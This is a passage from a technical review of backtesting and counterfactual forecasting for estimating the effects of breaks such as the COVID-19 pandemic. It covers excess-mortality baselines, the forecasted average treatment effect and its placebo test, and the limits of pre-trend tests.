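| September–November | 99% | 94% | 91% |

The conventional intervals have the best coverage over the whole year, but only because being too wide in autumn offsets being too narrow in winter. In winter, 15 percent of outcomes fell outside them, three times the stated share. The intervals from past errors have a better interval score overall (0.346 against 0.365, where lower is better), and their advantage is largest in winter (0.467 against 0.553). The conventional intervals scored better in summer.

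With conventional intervals, an excess of 8 to 12 percent in a single week is enough to fall outside the interval and count as unusual in most countries, whatever the season, but with intervals based on past errors, the excess may have to reach 16 percent in a winter week, and more in small populations. In France, the chance of a week with at least 10 percent excess deaths under ordinary conditions reaches 20 percent in winter and is close to zero in spring. A 10 percent excess in one winter week in Germany, the case the journalists had asked about, is within the normal error of the forecast.

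The table also tests the view itself. Duerst and Schöley used errors from forecasts up to 2016 to predict the size of errors over the next two years, with no structural break in between. The 95 percent intervals covered 91 percent of outcomes, so the later errors were somewhat larger than predicted. The test includes only a few winters, and a severe influenza season often hits neighbouring countries together, so one more bad winter could have changed the coverage noticeably.

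Duerst and Schöley acknowledge that the method depends on future errors resembling past ones. They argue, following earlier work by Alho and colleagues, that anyone who expects the errors to be different should explain why. Without an explanation, they regard similarity as the more conservative assumption. This is a fair response to general doubt, but a weaker one when someone has a specific reason to expect different errors, for instance that the fall in death rates had been slowing before the pandemic.

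Duerst and Schöley also found that errors hardly grew over a horizon of 100 weeks, so their intervals for the second year are as wide as those for the first. Their forecasts stop after two years and provide no evidence about later years. They write that counterfactual analysis becomes "less sensible" late in a pandemic. At that stage, they recommend using the intervals to judge how unusual current deaths are compared with pre-pandemic mortality.

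### When models agree on the past and disagree afterwards

In May 2022 the World Health Organization (WHO) published an estimate of 195,000 excess deaths in Germany for 2020 and 2021. The World Mortality Dataset, an international collection of death counts, had put the figure at 85,123. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) describes the WHO's monthly estimates, which cover the whole world.

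The WHO later gave two reasons for the German figure. It had scaled up the death counts to allow for late registration, which was unnecessary in a country with excellent records, and it had used a spline, a flexible curve, for the long-term trend. Ferenci examined the spline in *Comparing methods to predict baseline mortality for excess mortality calculations*. The WHO had fitted it to 2015–2019. German deaths had been rising but fell in 2019, and the spline bent down to follow that one year. It continued in a straight line after the last observation, so it projected a fall into 2020 and 2021. A straight line fitted to the same five years kept rising.

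A simplified example shows why a short backtest might miss this. Suppose a country has 900, 910, 920, 930 and 915 thousand deaths in five successive years. Fitting a straight line to all five years gives forecasts of 930 and 935 thousand for the next two. A flexible curve that continues the last drop gives 900 and 885 thousand. The forecasts differ by 80,000 deaths over the two years.

A pretend break before the fifth year leaves four earlier values to fit. They lie exactly on a line, so both methods forecast 940 thousand, which is 25 thousand too high. The methods also tie at earlier pretend breaks. The backtest cannot show which method is better, because their forecasts differ only after the series departs from its trend, and no test period before the real break follows such a departure. Five years of data give the flexible curve almost no opportunity to fail, but a longer record would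 probably contain other departures from the trend, and the curve would do badly in the years after them.

Ferenci argues that checking the model's fit to past German data and its forecasts would probably have exposed the problem, and suggests backtesting as a less subjective check. Ferenci also ran 1,000 simulations of death counts resembling Germany's, each time training every method on the years up to 2019 and scoring it on 2020–2023. The WHO's type of spline did well when restricted to gentle bends and very badly at the software's default flexibility, which the WHO had probably used. Straight lines were often accurate, but their results depended heavily on the starting year, and averages were nearly always worst.

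No method was best for every shape of trend that Ferenci simulated, and a country's history usually contains only one or two of those shapes. If deaths have followed a straight line for a decade, a backtest will favour a linear model, which may forecast poorly if the trend was about to bend.

Ignoring age can cause a similar problem. *Estimating excess mortality in high-income countries during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2023) notes that a model of total deaths without age groups implicitly assumes a smooth age pyramid. When an unusually large or small generation reaches old age, the number of deaths changes for a reason not reflected in the past trend. The paper also criticises extrapolating with smoothing splines because they react strongly to short-term fluctuations.

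*A factorial comparison of excess mortality models for Germany* (2026) began with 1,152 models. They differed in age groups, population data, time unit, length of training period and form of trend, and in whether they modelled the sexes together or separately. Excluding unstable combinations left 764, all fitted to 2000–2019 and extrapolated to 2020–2024. The estimates were highly sensitive to the age groups, the length of the training period and the form of the trend, but treating the sexes separately or switching the time unit made little difference.

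Changing only the training years can reverse the sign of an excess death estimate. In *Excess death estimates from multiverse analysis in 2009–2021*, Levitt, Zonta and Ioannidis (2023) calculated excess deaths in 33 countries against baselines that averaged past mortality. They used all 66 possible runs of one to eleven consecutive baseline years between 2009 and 2019. For 2020 and 2021 together, the estimate for Germany ranged from 4.3 percent fewer deaths than expected to 4.6 percent more. Estonia's ranged from −11.6 to 10.1 percent, and the United States' from 14.4 to 18.7 percent. Baseline choice mattered least in the United States because mortality there had fallen by only 2.6 percentage points over the decade, compared with 23.3 in South Korea.

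Which model performs best can also depend on the measure. In the overdose study by Krishna and colleagues, the models trained on monthly deaths from 2015 to 2018 and forecast 2019. A sequence-to-sequence network, which encodes a stretch of past data and decodes it into a forecast, had the lowest root mean square error, at 217 deaths a month. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries information forward from month to month, had an error of 293. But the LSTM's 95 percent intervals covered 97 percent of months, compared with 77 percent for the other network. Krishna and colleagues prefer the LSTM and say it also had the lowest error, which their table contradicts. They tested the models on only twelve months and also used the errors from those months to build the networks' intervals, so the coverage is not an independent check.

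They then compared the projections with actual deaths in 2020–2023. The LSTM missed these by 17 percent and SARIMA, a standard statistical model for seasonal series, by 24 percent. Krishna and colleagues present the LSTM's smaller error as evidence for it, although they also say that accuracy is undefined for a counterfactual. The second statement is right, because if the pandemic raised overdose deaths by 20 percent, a perfect counterfactual forecast would miss by about 17 percent of the actual figure, and a forecast that came closer would be wrong.

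### What backtests can rule out

Defenders of the view can reply that these ranges include many models that nobody should use. Mortality fell between 2009 and 2019 in all 33 countries that Levitt and colleagues studied, so a baseline of 2009 alone would have forecast far too many deaths in most later years. Levitt and colleagues agree that 2009 seems an inappropriate baseline for 2021. Backtesting would rule out that baseline and many of the other early ones, and the remaining estimates would be closer together.

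Nepomuceno, Klimkin and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction in *Sensitivity Analysis of Excess Mortality due to the COVID‐19 Pandemic*. They compared 16 combinations of method, type of death rate, baseline years and time unit in 26 countries to measure how much the estimates vary. They say that finding the best model would take cross-validation. The three methods that included a linear trend gave similar results. Most of the disagreement came from the simple average, which also did poorly in Schöley's test and Ferenci's simulations.

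Researchers have also used backtests to choose between models. Leger, Rizzi and Basellini (2025), in *Modelling and short-term forecasting of seasonal mortality*, compared three versions of the Serfling model on monthly data from 25 European countries. The first had a straight trend and a fixed seasonal pattern, the second let both change smoothly, and the third had a smooth trend and a fixed seasonal pattern. The third forecast past years most accurately. Its trend is a spline with a penalty for abrupt bends. This fits Ferenci's conclusion that the problem with the WHO's baseline was too much flexibility and that splines can forecast well.

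Some published studies ruled out methods using weaker tests. *On assessing excess mortality in Germany during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) compared three methods on earlier years, chose the one with the smallest errors within age groups, and used it to estimate an excess of about 1 percent in 2020. But the comparison used the same life table for all the years, a 2017/2019 table that gives the risk of death at each age. A forecaster in those earlier years could not have had that table.

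The German study of 2026 recommends only 208 of its 764 feasible models. It assessed them by how well they fitted the training data and by the excess deaths they implied for 2020–2024, rejecting models without age groups partly because their estimates were implausibly high. Neither criterion is a backtest, and rejecting a baseline because its estimate looks implausible means choosing the method based on an opinion about the answer. The rejected models may well be bad, but a backtest would have assessed them without relying on what happened after 2019.

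More fundamentally, Levitt and colleagues doubt that mortality would have kept falling even without a pandemic, because ageing populations and limited resources may slow further progress. A backtest on years of steady decline will favour models that continue the decline. Under those models, almost any interruption looks like excess death, including one that would have happened anyway. Both sides agree about the past, so past forecast errors cannot settle whether the decline would have continued.

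The other reply is that the rankings of countries are steadier than the levels. Of the 33 countries, the United States had the highest relative excess under 50 of the 66 baselines, and South Korea had the lowest under 59. Nepomuceno and colleagues found that rank correlations between their combinations were mostly above 0.9. All nine of Schöley's models gave the same five worst-affected countries and the same four least-affected ones, although they differed on whether Poland or Spain was hit hardest.

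The reason is similar to the one that makes differences between models observable. If a baseline is too high by the same percentage in every country, the ranking doesn't change. Errors that differ between countries can still change it. Lithuania was eleventh of the 26 countries when Nepomuceno and colleagues used the simple average of age-standardised rates, and first once they added a trend. Italy, with its old population, rose to first place when they used crude death rates, which do not adjust for age.

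The count of 50 out of 66 also gives old baselines the same weight as recent ones. Under the weighting by Levitt and colleagues that comes closest to a 2017–2019 baseline, average excess is 17.9 percent for Poland and 17.7 percent for the United States. The American lead depends partly on baselines that a backtest would have rejected. It is much more certain that both countries were among the worst affected.

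### When pandemic years return to the baseline

Each year after the break lengthens the forecast horizon, and agencies that monitor mortality cannot train on data from 2015–2019 forever. Euromomo kept those years as its reference period from 2020 to 2022. In spring 2023 it resumed adding new data but still left out three pandemic years. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention replaced the death counts for unusually deadly weeks with the number of deaths expected without a pandemic.

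Kandula, de Blasio and LeBlanc (2025), in *Real-time monitoring of excess mortality under a new endemic regime*, point out that "excess" can now mean either deaths above what would have happened if pre-pandemic trends had continued, or deaths above what to expect now that COVID-19 circulates like influenza. They consider the second meaning more reasonable for routine monitoring, but suggest following both for two or three years. They argue that the baseline for the second meaning should include pandemic data without removing or replacing the worst weeks.

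They tested two models on 19 European countries. One adapts the WHO's spline model, with separate trends by age and sex, and adjusts for population size. The other uses straight trends that can change slope at dates detected from the data. They backtested each model on periods before the pandemic, training it on a moving ten-year window and forecasting the next 52 weeks. Both were generally well calibrated, but around the turn of the year their forecasts were too high and their intervals covered too few outcomes. The spline model did better overall. Spline models, the family that had produced the German baseline of 2022, could therefore forecast well with more data and more detail about the population.

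Kandula and colleagues then forecast deaths up to June 2024 from three sets of training data, ending in December 2019, June 2022 and June 2023. Including pandemic years mainly widened the intervals, especially when the data ended in June 2022. In Finland, the model trained on data to June 2022 estimated a rising trend, which levelled off with another year of data.

The backtest measured errors one year ahead in years without a pandemic, so it does not apply equally to the three forecasts. The forecast from June 2023 has the same horizon, but its training data include a disturbance unlike anything in the test years. Because it predicts deaths with COVID-19 in circulation, though, it can be compared with later deaths to see whether it keeps missing in the same direction. The forecast from December 2019 has undisturbed training data but extends four and a half years. It is the only one of the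 three that estimates mortality without the pandemic, and the backtest's one-year errors are least informative about it.

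## Second view: the test should look for bias rather than accuracy

Botosaru, Giacomini and Weidner (2024), in *Forecasted Treatment Effects*, argue that analysts estimating an average effect over many units, such as schools, states or patients, should choose a forecasting model for its low bias rather than for the smallest errors on past data, which is the usual criterion. Random errors in different units largely cancel in the average, but a bias shared across units does not shrink as more units are added. A method with less accurate individual forecasts may therefore estimate the average effect better if it is less biased.

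Their method is for short panels, which have data on many units over only a few periods. The break affects every unit, so there are no unaffected units to compare against. The national death counts discussed under the first view are nearly the opposite, with few countries and hundreds of weeks for each.

### The estimator and its condition

For each unit i, the analyst forecasts the outcome h periods after the break from that unit's own pre-break data. The forecasted average treatment effect (FAT) is the average gap between outcome and forecast over the n units:

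FAT = (1/n) Σ [Yᵢ(1) − Ŷᵢ(0)]

Its expected value equals the true average effect if the forecasts meet a condition that Botosaru and colleagues call average unbiasedness:

(1/n) Σ E[Ŷᵢ(0) − Yᵢ(0)] = 0

E stands for the expected value, the mean over all possible random outcomes. The condition applies only to the average across units, so forecasts that are 2 points too high for half the schools and 2 points too low for the other half satisfy it.

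A second condition is that the average error satisfies a central limit theorem, so that random errors cancel as the number of units grows. The average error is then roughly normal, and its spread shrinks with more units. If the errors are independent with standard deviation s, the standard error of the average is s/√n. The condition also allows weak dependence between units, such as neighbouring schools.

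### How squared error picks the wrong forecast

Suppose that, without a reform, each of 1,000 schools would have gained one point a year on a national test, with independent noise of variance 1 around that trend. An analyst has three years of pre-reform scores and is considering two forecasts, both based on the latest two years available. One forecast is the mean of the two scores, and the other extends the straight line through them.

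In the backtest, the analyst forecasts the third year from the first two. For a school with expected scores of 51, 52 and 53, the mean forecasts 51.5 on average, which is 1.5 too low. The line forecasts 53 on average, which is right, but it is noisier. Its forecast is 2y₂ − y₁, where y₁ and y₂ are the two scores, so it doubles the noise in the second one. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the noise in the outcome plus the noise in the forecast:

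Mean: 1.5² + 1 + 0.5 = 3.75

Line: 0² + 1 + (4 + 1) = 6

A backtest scored on squared error selects the mean. After the reform, the mean of the last two years is again 1.5 too low on average, so an analyst who uses it overstates the reform's effect by 1.5 points. The standard error over 1,000 schools is √(1.5/1000), or about 0.04, so the wrong answer looks very precise. The line has no bias and a standard error of √(6/1000), or about 0.08.

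For an average over n schools, the expected squared error is 2.25 + 1.5/n with the mean and 6/n with the line. The mean is better for one school, the methods tie at two, and the line is better for three or more.

The backtest went wrong because it squared each school's error before averaging, so errors in opposite directions could not cancel as they do in the estimated effect. Averaging the signed errors first would have given a placebo effect of about 1.5 for the mean forecast and close to zero for the line. The analyst could also have run the backtest on the average score of all the schools. Botosaru and colleagues show that forecasting the average gives the same estimate as averaging the forecasts when every unit has data for the same periods and gets the same type of polynomial forecast. For the average score, the expected squared error is about 2.25 with the mean and 0.006 with the line.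 Squared error misleads here only when the analyst measures it on single schools and then uses the forecasts for an average.

### Which series need a trend

Botosaru and colleagues forecast each unit's outcome by fitting a polynomial in time to its last few pre-break values and extending the polynomial past the break. A polynomial of order 0 is a constant, so its forecast is the mean of those values. A polynomial of order 1 is a straight line, and one of order 2 is a parabola. Fitting a polynomial of order q requires at least q + 1 values.

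Their first theorem covers series with no deterministic trend, meaning a trend that follows a fixed function of time. Such a series may contain a mean-stationary process, which varies around a constant average, a random walk, which adds a mean-zero shock each period, or both. The theorem shows that forecasts of these series are unbiased for every polynomial order, as is any other weighted average of past values whose weights sum to 1.

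Both components have the same expected value in every period, so each past value is an unbiased forecast of a later one. A weighted average of unbiased forecasts is also unbiased if the weights sum to 1. A polynomial forecast is a weighted average of past values, and its weights sum to 1 because adding 10 to every past value raises the fitted curve, and so the forecast, by 10. Some of the weights can be negative, as in 2y₂ − y₁.

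The analyst therefore doesn't need to know whether a series is stationary or a random walk, which is hard to tell from five observations. The distinction doesn't affect bias, but it matters a great deal for accuracy, because the last value is the best forecast of a random walk and a long average is the best forecast of independent noise around a constant.

The second theorem adds a deterministic trend. The forecasts are unbiased if the polynomial's order is at least as high as the trend's. A parabola fitted to points on a straight line reproduces the line and continues it, but a constant cannot follow it. A random walk whose steps are upward on average counts as having a linear trend, so the polynomial must have at least order 1.

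Setting the order too high adds noise to the forecast but, unlike setting it too low, doesn't bias it. The table shows how much noise a higher order adds to a forecast one period ahead that uses as few values as possible. The last value before the break is y₀, the one before it is y₋₁, and so on. The noise in these values is again independent with variance 1.

| Order | Forecast | Variance of the error for one unit | Standard error over 1,000 units |
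|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | y₀ | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 2y₀ − y₋₁ | 6 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 3y₀ − 3y₋₁ + y₋₂ | 20 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 4y₀ − 6y₋₁ + 4y₋₂ − y₋₃ | 70 | 0.26 |

Fitting the straight line to five years instead of two lowers the variance from 6 to 2.1, provided the slope stayed the same. But if the polynomial's order is too low, a longer window makes the bias worse. Botosaru and colleagues ran a simulation with 1,000 units, a slope of 1 and slightly dependent noise. The mean of the last two periods overstated the effect by 1.50, and the mean of the last five overstated it by 3.00. The line through the last two periods had a bias of −0.003 and a standard error of 0.068.

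The formulas in the table also show what happens when an analyst corrects a forecast for its past bias, as the first view suggests. Suppose the analyst forecasts with the last value, y₀. A period earlier, the same method would have forecast y₋₁, and its error (outcome minus forecast) would have been y₀ − y₋₁. Adding that error to the new forecast gives 2y₀ − y₋₁, which is the straight-line forecast. Botosaru and colleagues show that correcting for the latest error raises the order by one, whatever the starting order, for forecasts one period ahead that use the fewest possible values. Correcting for bias therefore raises the variance as much as adding a trend does. If the series had no trend, correcting the last-value forecast triples the variance with no benefit.

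### Choosing the order

The analyst doesn't know the order of the trend and, as Botosaru and colleagues point out, can't estimate it consistently. Cross-validating for accuracy alone can't identify it either, for the reason shown in the schools example. Botosaru and colleagues advise plotting the average pre-break series and reporting results for several orders, such as 0 to 3, leaving out order 0 if the plot shows a clear trend.

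This advice is sensible, but the theorems assume that the weights do not depend on the data. An analyst who picks the order after looking at a plot or a backtest partly breaks that assumption. Reporting all the orders avoids the problem but may leave the reader with different answers.

Botosaru and colleagues also simulated series that had not yet settled into their long-run pattern, which the theorems do not cover. With 1,000 units and strong dependence between periods, a straight line had a bias of 0.59 even though the underlying trend was linear, while a parabola had a bias of −0.06. They compared these forecasts with a model that also estimates how strongly each period depends on the one before. Combined with a linear trend and a suitable estimation method, the model had a bias of −0.003. With an unsuitable method, its bias was −4.58 and its standard error 157.56. They argue for polynomials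 because an analyst with a short panel can't easily tell which of these two situations applies.

### The placebo test

To check for bias, Botosaru and colleagues compute the FAT at a pretend break. This amounts to a backtest scored by its average signed error across units. If the average differs from zero by more than its standard error can explain, that is evidence against the assumptions. A single pretend break gives hundreds of errors in a large panel, but only one in a single series.

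They applied the method to 36 US states that adopted no-fault divorce laws between 1969 and 1985, using five years of data before each adoption. Straight lines and parabolas both gave a small, statistically insignificant fall in female suicide rates over the five years after adoption, in agreement with earlier studies that used control groups. The placebo estimates were also insignificant, but they covered only one year ahead, so they are a weak check on the estimates for the fifth year. The agreement with earlier studies is also only modest evidence for the method, because a very imprecise method would often give an insignificant result too.

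### Shocks that reach every unit

The central limit theorem does not apply if an unforeseen shock affects all the units together. Botosaru and colleagues concede that their basic method assumes no unforecastable common shocks occur between the break and the date when the analyst measures the effect.

Suppose the test in the year after the reform is harder and lowers every school's score by 2 points. The estimated effect is then 2 points too low, whether the analyst has ten schools or 1,000. The analyst calculates the standard error from how much the estimates differ between schools. A shock that moves all of them equally doesn't change those differences, so the interval doesn't widen.

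Common shocks before the break also matter, and they affect the straight line more than the mean. If the harder test comes in the last year before the reform, the mean of the last two years falls by 1 point, but the forecast from the line through them falls by 4, because extending the line doubles the last value. If all the noise is common to every school, 1,000 schools give no more information than one, and the biased mean again has the smaller expected squared error.

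This limit matters for a method intended for universal policies and pandemics, because when a break affects everyone on the same date, its effect can't be separated from the effects of other events at that time. The divorce laws are an easier case because states adopted them in different years, so an unusual year for the whole country fell at different points before or after adoption in different states. When the timing doesn't vary, Botosaru and colleagues suggest using a control group, or another outcome that the other events affected but the break did not.

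One of their replications includes such a group. In the summer of 2015, many refugees arrived on Greek islands near the Turkish coast, while other islands nearby received far fewer. An earlier study compared the two groups and found that the arrivals raised the vote share of Golden Dawn, a far-right party, by 2.1 percentage points that September. Botosaru and colleagues used the same 96 municipalities, half of them on the islands with many arrivals, and forecast Golden Dawn's vote share in each from the previous two or three elections there. The table gives the average gap between outcome and forecast in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

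| Elections used | Forecast | Many arrivals | Few arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last two | Mean | 2.9 (1.6) | 0.8 (0.9) |
| Last two | Straight line | 5.4 (2.8) | 3.2 (2.6) |
| All three | Mean | 2.7 (1.2) | 0.6 (1.1) |
| All three | Straight line | 3.8 (2.5) | 1.7 (1.6) |
| All three | Parabola | 5.3 (3.6) | 3.0 (2.7) |

The difference between the two groups is about 2 points in every row, close to the original finding. An analyst who had only the islands with many arrivals would have estimated an effect of 2.7 to 5.4 points, depending on the polynomial. Forecasts that use a trend have larger gaps in both groups, so part of those gaps is probably forecast error that the groups share.

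For the placebo test, Botosaru and colleagues pretended that the refugees had arrived before the last of the three earlier elections. On the islands with many arrivals, the gap was −1.0 points (standard error 1.3) with order 0 and −0.9 (standard error 2.9) with a straight line. Both gaps are compatible with zero, but with a standard error of 2.9, the test could easily miss a bias of 2 points, as large as the effect. Botosaru and colleagues call this application a "worst-case" scenario for their method because it has so few units.

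### When accuracy is the better target

Accuracy matters more when the analyst wants the effect on each unit. *Causal inference and policy evaluation without a control group* (Cerqua, Letta and Menchetti, 2024) proposes the machine learning control method for this purpose. The analyst trains several machine learning algorithms on pre-break data, compares them by cross-validation designed for panels, and keeps the one with the most accurate forecasts. The analyst then subtracts its forecasts from the outcomes to estimate the effect on each unit. These estimates can be averaged or searched for the kinds of unit with the largest effects.

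Cerqua and colleagues used it to study the pandemic's effect on students in Italy's local labour markets. Performance fell generally, and most in areas that already had more unemployment, more inequality and less education, a pattern that an overall average would not have shown.

In the school example, the root-mean-square error of the estimated effect for a single school is 1.9 points with the mean and 2.4 with the line. The mean has a larger advantage if the analyst only wants to compare schools with each other, because its bias of 1.5 is the same for every school and cancels out. The random errors that remain are half as large as the line's. This advantage depends on the schools having similar trends. If some were improving faster than others, the mean would overstate the reform's effect most in those schools, and the analyst might conclude that the reform had helped them most.

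The objection of Botosaru and colleagues also applies to the machine learning control method when an analyst averages the estimated effects, because choosing an algorithm by accuracy can favour one that has some bias but less variance. But the method can also use post-break data on predictors that the break did not affect, such as temperature. This lets it account for a common shock like a heatwave, which a polynomial in time would miss. Cerqua and colleagues consider the two methods complementary, because polynomials are better suited to cases where only the outcome is available and machine learning is better suited to data with many predictors.

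Machine learning forecasts can also get average effects right in practice. Georgia Tech's *RCTs Against the Machine* describes a paper by Casey Wichman in which such forecasts recovered the effects measured in a randomised experiment on electricity pricing and information.

For a single series, such as Germany's, variance matters as much as squared bias because there are no other series whose errors could cancel its own. Across 1,000 independent series, chance bends like the one in the WHO's German baseline would point up about as often as down and mostly cancel out in the average. Adding up the weeks of a year helps less than adding more series, because a wrongly estimated trend pushes the forecasts for every week in the same direction.

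## Third view: a passed backtest can only fail to refute the model

The first two views use errors from before the break to estimate the error after it. Cho thinks a backtest cannot justify that estimate. Large errors at pretend breaks are evidence against a model, but small errors mean only that the test found no problem.

### Cho's identification theorem

An effect is identified if unlimited data of the available kind would determine it, given the stated assumptions. Cho proves that three assumptions identify the effect of a break that reaches everyone at once.

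Cho divides the influences on Y(0) into observed factors X, unobserved factors U, and noise that averages to zero. X always includes the date. In the bus example, X might be the date and the calendar month, and U would include petrol prices if the analyst has no data on them. The function h(X, U) is the expected value of Y(0) given both kinds of factor, and g(X) is its expected value given the observed factors alone.

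Consistency means that the observed series is Y(0) before the break and Y(1) after it, which requires the break to be one well-defined event with a known date. If a city abolishes fares and doubles the number of buses on the same day, an analyst can estimate only the joint effect. The no-anticipation assumption has the same meaning as before. Mean sufficiency, Cho's version of the stability assumption, requires that h(X, U) = g(X) in every period, before and after the break. This means that once an analyst knows the observed factors, learning the unobserved ones would not change the expected value of Y(0).

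Consistency and no anticipation make the pre-break outcomes observations of Y(0), so the analyst can learn g from them. Mean sufficiency lets the analyst use the same g after the break, and the estimated effect is the outcome minus g(X).

Write ĝ(X) for the forecast, which is the analyst's estimate of g(X). Its error has three parts:

Y(0) − ĝ(X) = [h(X, U) − g(X)] + [g(X) − ĝ(X)] + noise

The difference h − g is the influence of unobserved factors, and g − ĝ is the error in learning g from limited data. A backtest measures the sum of all three parts at dates before the break. If an unobserved factor starts to matter only after the break, h − g is zero at every pretend break, however large it becomes later.

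For example, if a rise in petrol prices would have added 5 percent to bus use in 2018 even with fares still in place, the analyst would attribute that increase to free travel. The passenger counts before 2018 would be the same with or without the later price rise, so no backtest on them can reveal it.

### What failing and passing mean

Cho concludes that a placebo check "can only falsify". In the study of handgun purchases, Cho backtested several models on the national average of background checks, forecasting one month ahead over a year. The 95 percent intervals from segmented regressions with straight or curved trends covered only 33 to 42 percent of the outcomes. An analyst using these regressions would have found an effect in most months, although nothing had happened. The intervals from Cho's own model, which widen with the horizon, covered at least 95 percent.

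This failure is mainly evidence against the regressions' intervals, which assume that the shape of the trend is certain. The central forecasts may have been reasonable. High coverage also does not show that a model's central forecast is good, since wide intervals can cover the outcomes even when the central forecast is poor.

A persistent placebo effect means that the model learned g badly, that people anticipated the break, or that mean sufficiency failed. Mean sufficiency covers every period, so a failure before the break contradicts it directly. An analyst could instead adopt a weaker assumption that covers only the periods after the break. *The role of parallel trends in event study settings* (2020) makes this distinction for studies with comparison groups, where diverging earlier trends are direct evidence against an assumption that covers all periods but at best indirect evidence against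 one that covers only later periods. Adopting the weaker assumption is reasonable if the analyst can explain what went wrong earlier and why it stopped. For example, a flood that kept buses off the roads in 2014 would spoil that year's backtest without making the 2018 forecast worse.

A failed backtest can also show the direction of an error. Cho studied how often 469 Ukrainian politicians posted on Facebook before and after Russia's invasion in February 2022. Backtests showed that women's posting was already rising slightly before the invasion. This trend raised the forecast of how often they would have posted without the invasion, so Cho treats the estimated increase for women as a lower bound.

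Two problems can also cancel and let a model pass. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) shows that an observed earlier divergence from a comparison group is the sum of a true difference in trends and any change in anticipation. Problems can also cancel in a single series. In the earlier example of a fuel tax that rises in July, suppose a slowing economy would have left June sales 2 percent below forecast, but drivers filling their tanks early raised them back to the forecast. A backtest for June would then show no error. The slowdown then makes the July forecast too high, which adds to the error from the full tanks.

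### How a forecast can pass and then go wrong

A factor that stayed constant before the break may start to move after it, as anxiety about gun restrictions did after the 2008 election. Suppose a government held petrol prices fixed from 2003 until early 2018 and then let them rise, just after the city had abolished bus fares. The backtests could not have detected a problem, because petrol prices did not change during the years they covered. Adding the price to the model would not help either, because the earlier data contain no information about how passengers respond when it changes.

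Changes in measurement work the same way. If the ticket gates have always missed 2 percent of passengers, the forecast and the outcome are both 2 percent too low, so the estimated percentage effect is unaffected. But if the city installs better gates in the month it abolishes fares, the extra passengers they count look like an effect of free travel.

The model may also have learned a disturbance in the training data as part of the normal pattern. Suppose bus use grew by 3 percent a year from 2003 to 2017, and 2 points of that came from a new suburb. A model whose only input is the date learns a trend of 3 percent and passes every backtest. If the suburb is full by the end of 2017, growth without free fares would have been 1 percent a year. The forecast is then about 2 percent too high in the first year and 4 percent in the second, and the estimated effect is too low by similar amounts. Cho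 points out that such a disturbance leaves placebo errors near zero because it is already part of the learned pattern.

An error too small to notice at a short horizon can be large at a longer one. Suppose monthly growth in a series slows by 0.1 units each month, while the forecast continues the latest month's growth. The error is 0.1 after one month and 0.1 × h(h + 1)/2 after h months, which is 7.8 after a year. If the series also varies randomly by a unit or so from month to month, a one-month backtest would almost certainly miss the slowdown.

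The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people change their decisions when the policy changes. This is a smaller problem for counterfactual forecasts than for forecasts of a new policy's effects. As Cho notes, behaviour that changes because of the break is part of the break's effect, while Y(0) describes behaviour without the break. The problem arises when policy would have changed even without the break.

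Suppose a city raised fares every January, and commuters bought annual passes in December to beat the increase. The city had decided to end the increases from 2020, and then the pandemic arrived in March of that year. A model trained on earlier years forecasts a rush for passes in December 2020. Even without the pandemic, there would have been no rush, because there was no increase to beat. The model would still have passed every backtest on earlier years, because the rush happened each December as predicted.

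Finally, an analyst may choose a training period because nothing went wrong in it. Suppose one year in ten has a severe influenza season that adds 8 percent to deaths. The chance of five years in a row without one is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. A baseline built on five such years is too low by 0.8 percent on average, because severe seasons would still have occurred without a pandemic. If the 95 percent intervals are based only on calm years and are too narrow to include a severe one, they cover about 86 percent of single years. The chance of at least one severe season in three years is 27 percent.

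A backtest within the calm years would not detect this. Cho compares the outcome with the expected value of Y(0), because nobody can know which accidents and epidemics a year without the break would have had. The expected value has to include such events at their usual rate. Leaving a strike or a heatwave out of the training data is therefore justified only if nothing similar could have happened after the break.

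### How much drift a backtest can detect

Even a problem that was present before the break may escape a backtest. Suppose a series rises by 0.5 per period on average, its changes are independent with a standard deviation of 1, and the analyst forecasts that it will stay at its last value. The one-step error then averages 0.5, with a standard error of 1. A two-sided test at the 5 percent level rejects the model if the error is beyond ±1.96. Writing Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, the chance of rejection is:

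Φ(−1.46) + Φ(−2.46) = 0.072 + 0.007 ≈ 0.08

The test detects the drift 8 percent of the time, compared with the 5 percent of the time it would reject a model with no drift. Eight periods after the break, the drift has added 8 × 0.5 = 4 to the forecast error.

The test is more informative when there are more errors to average. The table shows how its result changes the probability that the series has this drift, if drift and no drift are equally likely beforehand.

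| Independent one-step errors | Chance of detecting the drift | Probability of drift after a pass | Probability of drift after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 49% | 61% |
| 8 | 29% | 43% | 85% |
| 32 | 81% | 17% | 94% |

With eight errors, a failure is much stronger evidence than a pass, as Cho's view suggests. With a single error, neither result is strong evidence. With 32, a pass is good evidence against a drift of 0.5, so some passes are informative. But a pass is evidence only about drift that was already present before the break.

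Testing at the eight-period horizon gives the same result as the row with eight errors, because in this series an eight-period error is the sum of eight one-period errors. Its average is 4, but its standard deviation is √8, about 2.8.

Roth (2022), in *Pretest with Caution*, measured how serious this problem is in published economics studies that use difference-in-differences. This method compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. It assumes that the gap between the groups would have stayed constant without the treatment (parallel trends). Researchers usually check whether the gap was constant before the treatment, which amounts to backtesting a forecast that it will not change.

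Roth found 70 papers with plots of this kind in three leading journals between 2014 and mid-2018, and could examine 12 in detail. A study passed the usual check if none of its earlier gaps was individually significant. For each of the 12, Roth calculated how steep a steady drift would have to be for this check to detect it 80 percent of the time. The bias from such a drift was often about as large as the published effect, and sometimes larger. With such a drift, a 95 percent interval would have missed the true average effect more than half the time in ten of the 12 studies.

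With a gentler drift, which the check would detect half the time, the intervals missed the true effect 9 to 76 percent of the time, depending on the study. None of the 12 papers discussed how large a drift its data could rule out. Roth cautions that journals may favour papers whose checks found nothing, so published studies may have weaker tests than unpublished ones. The calculations also assume a steady drift. An accelerating drift would be harder to detect in the earlier periods and would cause larger errors later.

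A backtest can miss a violation even in a large sample. In simulations with 1,000 units, *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) found that a joint test of all the earlier periods detected a drift of 0.05 standard deviations per period 63 percent of the time. Adding earlier periods helps only if the violation would have appeared in them. Roth gives the example of a study of COVID-19 cases, where a researcher would learn very little from parallel trends before 2019.

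### Keeping only the studies that pass

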